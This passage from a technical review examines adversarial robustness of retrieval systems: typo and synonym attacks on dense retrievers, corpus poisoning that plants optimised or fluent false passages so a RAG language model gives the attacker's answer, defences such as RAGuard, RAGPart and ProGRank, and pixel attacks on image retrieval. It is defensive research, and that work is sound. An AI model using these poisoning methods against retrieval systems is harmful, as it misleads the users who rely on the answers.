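$$\text{typo training: }\ \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{q'\sim T(q)}\,D(q,q')\qquad\quad \text{PIAT: }\ \min_\theta\ \max_{d'\in\mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)}D(d,d')$$

where $T(q)$ is a distribution of random typos. Suppose a query has 100 equally likely typos, and five of them make the retriever lose the relevant passage. It keeps the passage 95% of the time on average, but an attacker who can choose the typo succeeds every time.

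Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas showed that the harm a typo does depends on which word it is in. With typos in random words, their best retriever, which used both augmentation and the contrastive loss, had an MRR@10 of 22.8. When they put typos only in phrases that the query shares with the relevant passage, often names, the score dropped to 17.6, even though fewer words could be changed. The same change lowered the undefended retriever's score from 15.1 to 10.5. They also found that typos did more harm in words that were rare in the training data. They did not run a worst-case search, which would try many typos against the model and keep the most harmful.

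Average performance is the right measure for misspelled queries, because users don't choose their typos to defeat the search engine. Focusing on the average also helps explain the small loss of accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* found that, at least for linear classifiers, the conflict between robustness and accuracy fades when the model may fail on a small share of changes to the input. Typos are also easier to handle than synonyms. A misspelling such as "comittee" hardly ever occurs in clean text, so a retriever can learn what it means without changing how it treats correctly spelled words. The synonyms that PRADA uses are ordinary words, and a model that learns to ignore the difference between two of them may need that difference elsewhere.

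One could test these explanations by training a retriever on the most harmful typos instead of random ones. If MRR on clean queries stayed the same, the worst-case search couldn't be the reason adversarial training reduces accuracy, and the use of real words would be the more likely cause.

### Retrievers built on large language models

Most of these experiments used BERT, but many newer retrievers use much larger language models. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested published models without adding a defence. They changed the queries of four datasets in five ways and measured the relative drop in nDCG@10.

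Misspelling one keyword per MS MARCO query lowered the score of Contriever, an older BERT-style retriever, by about 42%. BGE-M3, a newer BERT-style model, lost about 17%. Three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models (Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and GTE) lost 6% to 12%, slightly less than the 13% that CharacterBERT lost after dual self-teaching. The comparison with CharacterBERT is rough because the two studies used different quality measures, but typo training seems less necessary for retrievers built on large language models. Li and colleagues suggest that pre-training on large amounts of messy web text may explain the smaller losses, though they didn't test this.

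Further training may undo some of the advantage. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which also use large language models but specialise in queries that require reasoning, lost about 27%.

Synonyms remain a problem for every model. Replacing one word of an MS MARCO query with a synonym lowered all of their scores by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing the query lowered them by 13% to 20%. RoDR had trained on synonyms, but its MRR@10 still fell by 21% to 24% when Chen, Luo and colleagues swapped one in. Removing common words such as "the" lowered the scores of the newer study's models by only 3% to 10% on MS MARCO.

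Query length explains part of this pattern. The average MS MARCO query has only six words, so when one changes, few remain to convey the meaning. On HotpotQA, whose queries average 17.6 words, paraphrasing lowered performance by only about 3%. On Google questions, swapping two words of a query lowered Contriever's performance by about 3%, usually a smaller drop than for the retrievers built on large language models. Most of those models read text from left to right, so a swap changes the context of every word in between. But when Li and colleagues converted a small one to read in both directions, it improved little, perhaps because they retrained it on too little data.

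Some of the loss from synonyms may come from bad substitutions rather than a weakness in the retriever. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, "when did the apple iphone se come out" becomes "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which is ungrammatical. Other swaps may change what the user is asking for, and a retriever that returned the same list would be wrong. The human filter proposed for documents would be useful here too. If the drop stayed above 20% on swaps that people accept as equivalent, it would show a real weakness, and training on those swaps could reduce it without teaching the model to ignore differences in meaning.

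## Training dense retrievers on poisoned passages

Corpus poisoning plants new passages in the collection, whereas typos and synonyms change a user's query. An obvious remedy is to use the planted passages as negatives in training, so that the retriever learns to score them below the true passage. Researchers have hardly tested this. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of defences but lists only two ways to train a retriever for robustness, on hard negatives and on typos. In the few published experiments, training on poisoned passages barely reduced clean accuracy but also gave very little protection.

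### Planted passages as negatives

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) uses the hinge loss with a margin of 0.2 and the planted passage as the negative. The score is the cosine similarity of the query and passage vectors. If the true passage scores 0.80, the loss is 0.15 when the planted passage scores 0.75 and zero when it scores 0.60 or less.

The margin of 0.2 matters because a planted passage can do harm without ranking first. To enter the top $K$, it only has to outscore the $K$-th best clean passage, whose score *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* calls the corpus competition level. If the tenth-best clean passage scores 0.65, a planted passage scoring 0.75 may rank second, and a language model given the top ten will read it. Tamber and colleagues train on irrelevant passages that contain the query itself, but their loss for these passages is zero once the true passage scores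 higher, so it would already be zero in this example.

PIAT trains a reranker to return an altered passage to its original rank. A planted passage has no original rank, so it needs a different training target. If the passage is a string of unrelated words, it answers no query, so the label "irrelevant" is always correct. The retriever can learn to reject such strings without treating ordinary text differently, so it should lose little clean accuracy.

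Fluent false passages are harder to defend against. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, give the example of a passage that puts Mount Everest in Spain. Like the true passage, it is about Everest's location, so a retriever that measures similarity of topic has no basis for rejecting it. They argue that a defence at the retrieval stage can't stop such passages, except perhaps by training on more hard negatives. That training would have to make the retriever highly sensitive to a single changed word, whereas training on synonyms makes it less sensitive. And a retriever without information about where Everest is could only memorise the answer or learn to recognise the style of the false passages.

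A planted passage can also be retrieved for any query, whereas in the reranking experiments the defender knew which 100 candidates belonged to each query. Training a dense retriever lowers a planted passage's score for the training query, but the passage may still rank highly for thousands of others.

### Nonsense passages as negatives

In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) trained a retriever on garbled passages. Their attack produces a garbled counterpart of a real passage with nearly the same vector, so the retriever tends to return both for the same queries. They took 7,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages from the MS MARCO training data, made one garbled negative for each pair, and fine-tuned SimLM, a BERT-based retriever, with the contrastive loss.

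They then tested the model on six datasets. The attack success rate fell on all six, by a relative 7.9% on average, and average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002. Before this training, the attack succeeded for 69% of queries on average, so a relative drop of 7.9% would bring that to about 64%.

Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the planted passage outranks at least one relevant passage, which is easy when a query has many relevant passages. TREC 2019 queries have about 95 each, and the attack on the original model succeeded for 98.4% of queries, although the planted passage reached the top ten for only 43.4%. Quora queries have fewer than two relevant passages on average, and the attack succeeded for 4.3% of queries, but the planted passage reached the top ten for 32.0%. Li and colleagues don't report how often planted passages reached the top ten after adversarial training, the figure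 that matters most to users.

They call the experiment preliminary, and its 7,000 pairs are only 1.3% of the MS MARCO training data. Even this many took around 230 hours of computing, because the attack needs about two minutes per passage. They also didn't fine-tune SimLM on the same pairs without the garbled negatives, so the extra 0.002 may simply come from more training. They don't say whether they ran a new attack on the fine-tuned model. If they reused the old passages, the true benefit could be even smaller.

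The result on clean data, at least, agrees with other work. When Tamber and colleagues trained retrievers on HotFlip's token swaps, average nDCG@10 fell from 57.0 to 56.3 out of 100 at the strongest setting. When they trained with small shifts to the token vectors instead, it rose from 57.0 to 57.4.

### Fluent falsehoods as negatives

Kumar and colleagues trained on falsehoods instead. They had a language model rewrite true passages in three ways, by adding invented facts, by reversing key facts, or by inserting faulty reasoning. In 30% of the training triples, the negative was such a rewrite of the triple's own true passage. In the rest it was a random clean passage. They fine-tuned MiniLM, a small retriever, for three epochs, and trained a second copy on clean triples only. (The defence in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) is also called RAGuard,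 but it is a different system.)

The table gives the results on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. An attack succeeds if a false passage outranks the true one and also misleads the language model that writes the answer. Only questions for which the retriever returned a false passage are included. The numbers of successes are calculated from the published rates.

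| Poisoned share | Recall@5, clean training | Recall@5, adversarial training | Successful attacks, clean training | Successful attacks, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.301 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.268 | 0.323 | 2 of 33 | 3 of 33 |
| 10% | 0.259 | 0.319 | 7 of 69 | 5 of 69 |
| 20% | 0.256 | 0.327 | 4 of 139 | 9 of 139 |
| 30% | 0.256 | 0.318 | 10 of 190 | 13 of 190 |

Kumar and colleagues write in their summary that adversarial training reduces attack success. It did so only in the 10% setting, by two questions. Over all four settings, 30 attacks succeeded against the adversarially trained retriever and 23 against the one without adversarial training. These numbers are too small to show that the training did harm, but there is no sign in them that it helped.

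The recall figures look better but are hard to interpret. Adding passages to a collection can only push the others down the ranking, so a retriever shouldn't find more true passages in a poisoned collection than in a clean one. Yet the adversarially trained retriever's recall rises from 0.301 to 0.323 when 5% of the data is poisoned. Either the collections differ in some other way or the scores come from different versions of the model.

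The first row does not have this problem. On the clean collection, adversarial training gained 19 questions in 1,000, while MRR stayed almost the same (0.200 and 0.201). Some of the gain may come from memorisation, a risk that Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Their dataset and their scores both cover 1,000 questions, so they probably tested the retriever on questions it was trained on. Some may also come from using rewrites of the true passage as negatives, which are much harder than random passages. Harder negatives also improved RoDR's clean accuracy.

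RAGuard also filters passages after retrieval. The language model answers once with all five passages and then once with each passage removed in turn, and the system discards the passage whose removal changes the answer most or makes the model more certain. No attack succeeded in the tests with this filter, whichever retriever was used, so retraining the retriever added no measurable protection beyond the filter's.

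### What a near-zero baseline can show

Kumar and colleagues also tested the retriever on NFCorpus, a medical collection. With 30% of the data poisoned, attack success was 0.008 after clean training and 0.007 after adversarial training. Recall@5 on the clean collection was 0.019 and 0.018, respectively.

Attacks on medical text rarely succeeded, so the protection's apparent failure to carry over there is weak evidence against it. Of 2,481 eligible queries, about 20 attacks succeeded against one retriever and about 17 against the other. Even a perfect defence would have lowered the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Successes would have had to fall to about nine before chance became an unlikely explanation for the drop.

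The low rate doesn't mean NFCorpus is safe. The attack in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* never failed on that collection, which the paper links to weak competition from the clean documents. Kumar and colleagues did not optimise their rewrites against the retriever, and they accept that their results may therefore understate what a real attacker could do.

The recall figures are just as uninformative, because a retriever that misses the true passage 98% of the time has little accuracy to lose. The low recall may partly reflect how correct results were counted. NFCorpus has 323 test queries with about 38 relevant documents each, or roughly 12,300 pairs, which is close to the 12,344 samples in Kumar and colleagues' dataset. If each sample accepts only one document as correct, even a perfect retriever would find it in the top five only about 13% of the time. So the test gives no evidence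 that the training works on unfamiliar text, and it can't rule out that the training reduces accuracy there.

### How exposed current retrievers are

The choice of retriever seems to matter far more than either of these training methods. In their 2026 study of retrievers built on large language models, Li and colleagues had full access to each model. They optimised 50 passages for queries outside the test set, planted them in collections of millions, and counted the test queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

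| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever's weakness comes partly from its use of the dot product, because a planted passage can score higher just by having a longer vector. Cosine similarity ignores length. Among the other seven models, those whose passage vectors point in more similar directions were easier to poison on MS MARCO (correlation 0.91). But when Li and colleagues trained a retriever to spread its vectors out, it did not become consistently more robust, so the similarity in direction may be a symptom of the weakness and not its cause.

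Passages built for one retriever almost never worked on another. In every pairing, they reached the top 20 for less than 1% of queries. An attacker who knows nothing about the model would therefore gain little from this attack, though it might work for an attacker with a good imitation of the model.

GTE's zeros are impressive, but they apply to one attack with a fixed amount of search. Pathmanathan and colleagues ran a similar attack on the retriever Multilingual E5, and the attack's success rate rose from 16% after 30 rounds of search to 90% after 100. They also tested a fluent attack, in which a language model paraphrases the harmful document. Against GTE Large, an earlier model also called GTE, it succeeded for 70% of queries, compared with 10% for the token-swapping attack. Attacks are also easier when they target a narrower set of queries. In *TROPT* (2026), ten passages planted among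 MS MARCO's eight million reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of unseen queries about Harry Potter on the two models tested.

### Defences that leave the weights alone

The alternative to retraining is to change how the system uses the retriever. Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two such methods. RAGPart cuts every document into five fragments and computes a vector for each. It averages these vectors in different combinations, searches with each combination, and returns the documents that appear most often. If the attacker's text is in only one or two fragments, averaging dilutes it. RAGMask hides a few tokens at a time in the documents already retrieved. If hiding them lowers a document's similarity to the query by more than a threshold, it removes them permanently and ranks the documents again.

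The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy on Natural Questions. The clean columns give the share of questions for which the retriever found at least one relevant document, and the attack columns give the share for which it returned at least one document planted by the fluent attack. RAGPart averages three fragments at a time.

| Retriever | Clean, undefended | Clean, RAGPart | Clean, RAGMask | Attack, undefended | Attack, RAGPart | Attack, RAGMask |
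|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

The protection is strong, but clean performance falls. On average, the share of questions with a relevant document drops from 74% to 49% with RAGPart and to 61% with RAGMask, although the paper describes clean performance as preserved. None of the retraining methods discussed here causes a loss nearly this large.

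Much of RAGPart's loss in accuracy seems to come from splitting the text into fragments. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, averaging all five fragments leaves only one combination, so there is no vote, yet the clean score still fell from 74% to 60%. With 20 fragments it was 26% or less. An answer is often contained in one sentence, and averaging dilutes that sentence as well as the attacker's text.

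RAGMask's threshold controls how much accuracy the defence loses. In the same FiQA test, the attack succeeded 95% of the time without a defence. A threshold of 0.01 cut this to 7% but lowered the clean score from 74% to 66%. At 0.05, the clean score was 73% and the attack succeeded 28% of the time, a trade-off many search engine operators might prefer. RAGMask's main results are less clear because the tables list a mask of one token for the clean scores and ten for the attacked ones. If those labels are right, the clean and attacked scores come from different settings.

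Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, rely on the idea that a planted passage owes its high score to a few fragile matches. Their method disturbs each query-passage pair slightly, 20 times over, by randomly hiding tokens and switching off parts of the network. Each time it computes $g_r$, the gradient of the similarity score with respect to a small set of the retriever's parameters, and it then measures how well the $R$ gradients agree:

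$$\mathrm{Rep}=\frac{\big\lVert\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}g_r\big\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

The agreement measure is 1 if all the gradients are the same and 0 if they cancel out. ProGRank uses this measure and a related one to lower the scores of passages with poor agreement, without changing any weights. It mostly leaves low-scoring passages alone because they can't reach the top.

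In tests with three attacks and no defence, the language model gave the attacker's answer to 68% to 88% of questions, depending on the dataset. ProGRank reduced this to at most 3%, and attacks designed to evade it raised the rate only to 5%. With an earlier version of RAGuard, the rate was still 30% to 38%, so the perfect record of RAGuard's filter depended on weak attacks. But the poisoned passages competed with only 50 clean passages per question, far fewer than in a real collection.

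ProGRank's effect on accuracy when there is no attack varies by dataset. Answer quality fell by 31% on HotpotQA (from an F1 score of 0.440 to 0.304) and by 14% on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.175 to 0.225, but the reported averages and spreads are consistent with just two runs, scoring 0.15 and 0.20 without ProGRank and 0.15 and 0.30 with it. With about 20 questions per run, that gain would be two answers. Filters can also mistake honest text for an attack more systematically. *GuardRAG* (2026), which removes suspicious clusters of retrieved passages, may discard good passages because they agree with each other.

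Retraining with planted negatives left clean accuracy about the same and stopped few attacks, if any, while the other defences stopped most attacks but often returned worse results when there was no attack. The retraining experiments were too small to show how a million planted negatives would affect either clean accuracy or protection against attacks. Retraining also requires a search engine to recompute the vector of every stored passage once, but later searches are as fast as before. RAGPart has to store ten averaged vectors per document, and answering a question with ProGRank took almost five seconds.

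## Image retrieval under pixel perturbations

Adversarial training hardly changed the clean accuracy of text retrievers, but it often reduces the clean accuracy of image retrievers by a quarter or more. Attacks on image search are also much more damaging, because an attacker who changes pixels can follow the gradient instead of trying synonyms one by one.

### Ranking images by distance

In this kind of search, the query is a photograph, and the system looks for others that show the same thing, such as the same species of bird or the same product. A network $f$ turns each image into a vector of length 1, and the system ranks candidates by their distance from the query, $d(q,c)=\lVert f(q)-f(c)\rVert$. Researchers call this deep metric learning. The usual loss is the triplet loss, which is the hinge loss with distances in place of scores:

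$$L=\max\big(0,\ \beta+d(a,p)-d(a,n)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the anchor image, used as the query, $p$ is an image of the same class, and $n$ is an image of another class. The margin $\beta$ is usually 0.2. The main measure of accuracy is recall at 1 (R@1), the share of queries whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) lets an attacker change every pixel by up to a fixed limit. The attack repeats the sign step of FGSM many times and, after each step, pulls back any pixel that exceeds the limit. A longer version, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), tests the attack on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with a limit of 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The attack moved photographs from the middle of the ranking to the very top, and others from the top 1% to the very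 bottom. When it altered the query instead, R@1 could fall to zero. By comparison, PRADA lowered the MRR of an undefended BERT reranker by only 16%.

### Why the vectors collapse

Mądry and colleagues defended classifiers by training them on images altered to make the loss as large as possible. Zhou and colleagues found that the same defence fails when applied to triplets in image retrieval. The network collapses, giving all images nearly the same vector, and can no longer tell them apart.

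The loss makes collapse likely. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) calls the difference $H=d(a,p)-d(a,n)$ the hardness of a triplet. Suppose the positive image is at distance 0.5 from the anchor and the negative at 0.9, so $H=-0.4$ and the loss is zero. If an attack changes the distances to 1.0 and 0.6, $H$ rises to 0.4 and the loss to 0.6. A collapsed network, which is useless for retrieval, has $H=0$ for every triplet, so its loss is 0.2 whatever the attacker does. As long as attacks keep the average loss above 0.2, training can reduce it by collapsing the network.

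In *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* (2024), Tian, Lin and colleagues trained three networks on strong attacks without any safeguard. The networks' R@1 on CUB was 0.8%, 4.4% and 7.8%.

### Limiting the attack during training

The 2020 defence, embedding-shifted triplet (EST), avoids collapse by training on images altered by a less focused attack, which moves each image's vector as far as possible from its original position, in any direction. But some of these moves make a triplet easier, for instance by pushing the negative image away from the anchor, and the network learns nothing from a triplet whose loss is zero.

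The anti-collapse triplet (ACT), from the 2021 paper, instead pulls the positive and negative images towards each other:

$$(r_p,r_n)=\arg\min_{r_p,\,r_n}\ \lVert f(p+r_p)-f(n+r_n)\rVert$$

Training then uses the triplet loss to separate the positive and negative images again. By the triangle inequality, the hardness of the altered triplet can't exceed the distance between these two images after the attack. If the attack succeeds completely, that distance is zero and the loss is 0.2, the same as for a collapsed network. If the network keeps the positive image closer to the anchor than the negative one despite the attack, the loss is lower, so collapse no longer has an advantage.

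Zhou and Patel's method, hardness manipulation, sets a target $H_D$ for the attack directly. The attacker minimises

$$\big(\max(0,\ H_D-\tilde H)\big)^2$$

where $\tilde H$ is the hardness of the altered triplet, and stops on reaching the target. With $H_D=2$, the highest possible value, this is the full min-max problem. If the target is the triplet's original hardness, it is standard training.

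Zhou and Patel's preferred schedule, the linear gradual adversary, sets $H_D=-\ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss at the previous training step, capped at 0.2. Early in training the loss is high and the target is near $-0.2$, so the attack is mild. As the loss falls, the target rises towards zero, but it shouldn't reach zero, because an attack that exactly reaches its target leaves a loss of $0.2-\ell$, which equals $\ell$ only when $\ell$ is 0.1. Zhou and Patel did see training settle at about half the margin, although they attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation.

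They also tried adding another consistency loss, which penalises the network if an altered anchor is further from the original anchor than the positive image is.

### The cost on bird photographs

The table gives results on CUB. The attack in the third column moves the query's vector as far as it can. The empirical robustness score (ERS) averages ten measures of resistance to attacks, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues' method, CA-TRIDE, alternates between attacking the anchor and attacking the other two images, and weakens its attacks when a collapse seems near.

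| Training | Clean R@1 | R@1 under attack | ERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.9 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| EST | 8.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| ACT | 27.5 | 11.1 | 33.9 |
| Hardness manipulation | 36.5 | 16.5 | 35.9 |
| Hardness manipulation with consistency term | 34.9 | 17.9 | 36.0 |
| CA-TRIDE | 34.9 | 21.6 | 38.6 |

(Tian and colleagues list the undefended R@1 as 58.9, but their other three clean scores for that model match the earlier papers exactly, so this is probably a misprint for 53.9.)

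Hardness manipulation loses 17.4 points on clean queries and gains 16.5 under attack, so it beats no defence on average only if attackers alter more than half of all queries. The threshold was 28% for vanilla adversarial training of a BERT reranker. The consistency term lowers clean recall slightly further and hardly changes the ERS. It also lowered clean recall by one to two points on the other two collections Zhou and Patel tested.

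Part of hardness manipulation's lead over ACT comes from its training triplets. The methods in the first three rows use random triplets, while hardness manipulation uses a sampling method that favours difficult ones. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that this explains much of their high clean recall. When they gave ACT the same sampling, its clean R@1 rose from 27.5 to 39.4, but its ERS fell to 24.2. An undefended network with this sampling reached 55.7, so a fair estimate of hardness manipulation's loss in clean R@1 is 19 points. The same mismatch in sampling makes the loss look negligible on a collection of car photographs, where R@1 was 62.5 without the defence and 62.3 with it.

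The ERS can also be badly misleading. In one of Zhou and Patel's runs, with the target fixed at $H_D=0$, the network collapsed to a clean R@1 of 0.8, yet its ERS was 29.7, not far below ACT's. A third of that score came from a single measure, how far an attack can move a vector. A network that gives every image the same vector gets the maximum score on that measure. Tian and colleagues proposed a replacement that measures how much of the attacker's intended change fails to happen. For attacks on recall, this is the attacked R@1 divided by the clean R@1, so a model can improve its score by getting worse on clean queries.

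### Binary codes

Search systems for large image collections often use hashing, in which a network turns each image into a short binary code and the system compares codes by counting the bits that differ. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) describes ATRDH as the first effective adversarial training method for such systems. ATRDH is another consistency method because it pulls the code of an altered image towards the code of the original.

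Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (SAAT), use class labels to compute a "mainstay code" for each image, which is close to the codes of relevant images and far from those of irrelevant ones. With bits written as $+1$ and $-1$, each mainstay bit is the sign of the relevant images' average for that bit minus the irrelevant images' average. If 60% of the relevant images and 80% of the irrelevant ones have $+1$, the averages are 0.2 and 0.6, so the mainstay bit is $-1$. The attacker perturbs an image to move its code away from the mainstay code, and adversarial training adjusts the network to bring the perturbed image's code back toward it.

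The table shows mean average precision for 32-bit codes. This measure rewards placing relevant images early in the list. Yuan and colleagues attacked the models again after training them, so these results don't depend on outdated attacks. They used HAG, an attack that pushes a query's code away from its original value.

| Photographs | Clean: standard | Clean: ATRDH | Clean: SAAT | Attacked: standard | Attacked: ATRDH | Attacked: SAAT |
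|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLICKR-25K | 82.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 21.7 | 42.4 | 43.8 |
| NUS-WIDE | 77.5 | 64.6 | 60.5 | 13.3 | 41.9 | 52.7 |
| MS-COCO | 57.4 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 34.0 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as slight, but it is 8 to 17 points for SAAT. On NUS-WIDE and MS-COCO, the consistency method keeps more clean accuracy than SAAT but gives less protection. With three other hashing models on NUS-WIDE, however, SAAT had the better clean score in all three cases.

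### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

More recently, researchers have started from large pretrained networks and tried not to damage them. One such network, OpenAI's CLIP, gives an image and a matching caption similar vectors. Supervised adversarial fine-tuning trains CLIP to match an altered image to the name of its class. FARE, an unsupervised method, trains it to give the altered image the same vector that a frozen copy of the original CLIP gives the unaltered image. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes FARE as a remedy for overfitting in the supervised method.

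*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares supervised and unsupervised adversarial training on finding similar images. The unsupervised models were much more accurate on clean queries, in some cases nearly as accurate as the original CLIP, and attacks reduced their accuracy only slightly. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes CLIP's text encoder robust too. When one or two characters in a caption query were altered, the robust models found the right image far more often than ordinary CLIP, but they were slightly less accurate on clean captions.

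The most informative experiment is on place recognition, in which a robot or car photographs its surroundings and looks for the closest match among images with known locations. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked two such systems, SuperVLAD and BoQ, both built on the pretrained image model DINOv2. Changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 reduced R@1 to 0.2% or less.

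Their defence, ARAFT, adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One requires an altered query to rank its most distant correct match above the wrong ones. The other, the anchor term, is FARE's:

$$\lVert f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $x'$ is the altered query, $x$ the original, $f_\theta$ the network in training and $f_0$ the frozen original network. Plain adversarial training had the same attack and training schedule but no anchor term, and a hinge loss for the ranking. The table gives average R@1 over four test sets, each method at its most robust point in training.

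| System and training | Clean | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, original | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SuperVLAD, plain adversarial | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| SuperVLAD, ARAFT | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| BoQ, original | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BoQ, plain adversarial | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| BoQ, ARAFT | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

Against the weaker attack, ARAFT is about as robust as plain adversarial training and keeps ten more points of clean recall. For SuperVLAD, this means the defence's gains on attacked queries outweigh its losses on clean ones once 21% of queries are attacked, compared with 33% for plain adversarial training. Against the stronger attack, ARAFT gives up robustness to keep clean accuracy. In an ablation on the street scenes of MSLS, one of the test sets, removing the anchor term lowered clean R@1 from 60.4 to 50.0 but raised R@1 under the stronger attack from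 10.3 to 19.8.

Kira and colleagues also included a control that most studies of adversarial training lack, a copy of SuperVLAD fine-tuned in the same way but without attacks. This copy lost 2.8 points of clean recall on MSLS, compared with 9.4 for ARAFT. On Nordland, a set with strong seasonal changes, it lost 6.5 points, compared with 17.0 for ARAFT. Fine-tuning alone therefore accounts for about a third of ARAFT's loss on these two sets.

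### Why images cost more than text

Vanilla adversarial training lowered BERT's clean MRR by 2%. On images, plain adversarial training lowered SuperVLAD's clean R@1 by 27%, and hardness manipulation lowered the bird network's by about a third. No experiment has compared text and images under matched conditions, so any explanation of the difference is partly conjecture.

Attack strength is the best-supported explanation. Zhou and Patel varied the number of steps the attacker could take during training and kept the pixel limit fixed. Going from 2 steps to 32 lowered clean R@1 on CUB from 47.5 to 36.5 and raised the ERS from 11.7 to 35.9. Training against a better search therefore reduces clean accuracy more, and PRADA's search is weak. But HotFlip also follows gradients, and training on it lowered the nDCG of Tamber and colleagues' retrievers by only 0.7 points, so attack strength is probably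 not the whole explanation.

The size of the perturbation set may also matter. An image attacker can change every pixel, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, while PRADA changes only a few words. This is still conjecture for retrieval, because each of the main experiments here used one fixed pixel limit in training. Training the same network with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels would test it.

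Pretraining alone doesn't seem to preserve clean accuracy. SuperVLAD and BoQ started from a much stronger pretrained model than the small network used for birds, yet they still lost 22 to 25 points under plain adversarial training. The anchor experiment shows that staying close to the pretrained model helps. Nobody has trained otherwise identical retrievers with and without pretraining to see whether the loss differs.

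Small training sets are another plausible cause, but the evidence conflicts. With random triplets for both models, ACT lost 49% of clean R@1 on CUB (about 6,000 training images), 31% on the cars (about 8,000) and 24% on a set of online products (about 60,000). In hashing, SAAT lost less on the smaller training set, with a drop of 11% on FLICKR-25K (5,000 images) and 22% on NUS-WIDE (10,500). These collections differ in much more than size, so a proper test would train on random subsets of different sizes from one collection.

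The image tests may also be harder. CUB's test photographs show species that are absent from the training set, whereas the MS MARCO test queries come from the same search logs as the training queries. Kira and colleagues' results suggest that such differences between training and test data matter a lot. ARAFT lowered SuperVLAD's clean recall by 1.6 points on Pitts30k, a set of city views, but by 21 points on SPED, where the season and lighting differ strongly from the training images.

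## How model size, data and loss weights move the trade-off

Most of the experiments so far trained a model of one size on one amount of data, so the loss of clean accuracy they measured might shrink in larger systems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* by training retrievers of many sizes. They concluded that robustness improves predictably with scale, that it depends more on data while clean accuracy depends more on model size, and that an adaptive loss weight can make scaling as much as 2.5 times as efficient. Their tables support the first conclusion fairly well, the second only partly, and the third hardly at all.

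### Contrastive entropy

MRR changes only when passages swap places in the ranking, so it often misses small differences between models. *Scaling Laws For Dense Retrieval* (Fang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a smoother measure called contrastive entropy. This is the contrastive loss used in training, computed on test queries with 256 random passages as the irrelevant ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of the relevant passage's share of the total when the passages' exponentiated scores are added up, so lower values are better. A model that gives all 257 passages the same score has a contrastive entropy of 5.5. An average of 0.05 means that the relevant passage typically gets 95% of the total.

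Contrastive entropy closely tracks ranking quality among models trained in the same way. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, trained 35 BERT-style retrievers with one recipe and found a correlation of −0.985 between this loss and MRR@10. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) also uses contrastive entropy because it registers small improvements.

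But contrastive entropy also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which doesn't affect the ranking. If the relevant passage scores 6 and the other 256 score 0, the loss is 0.49. Doubling every score lowers it to 0.002 without changing the ranking. Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking*, with rerankers trained on a pairwise loss. From models with up to 150 million parameters, they predicted the nDCG@10 of a 400-million-parameter model with a typical error of 0.009. Their prediction of its contrastive entropy was off by almost 1, because contrastive entropy got worse between 150 million and 400 million parameters. So it is risky to compare two training methods by contrastive entropy, since one may simply produce smaller gaps between scores.

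### A power law with a floor

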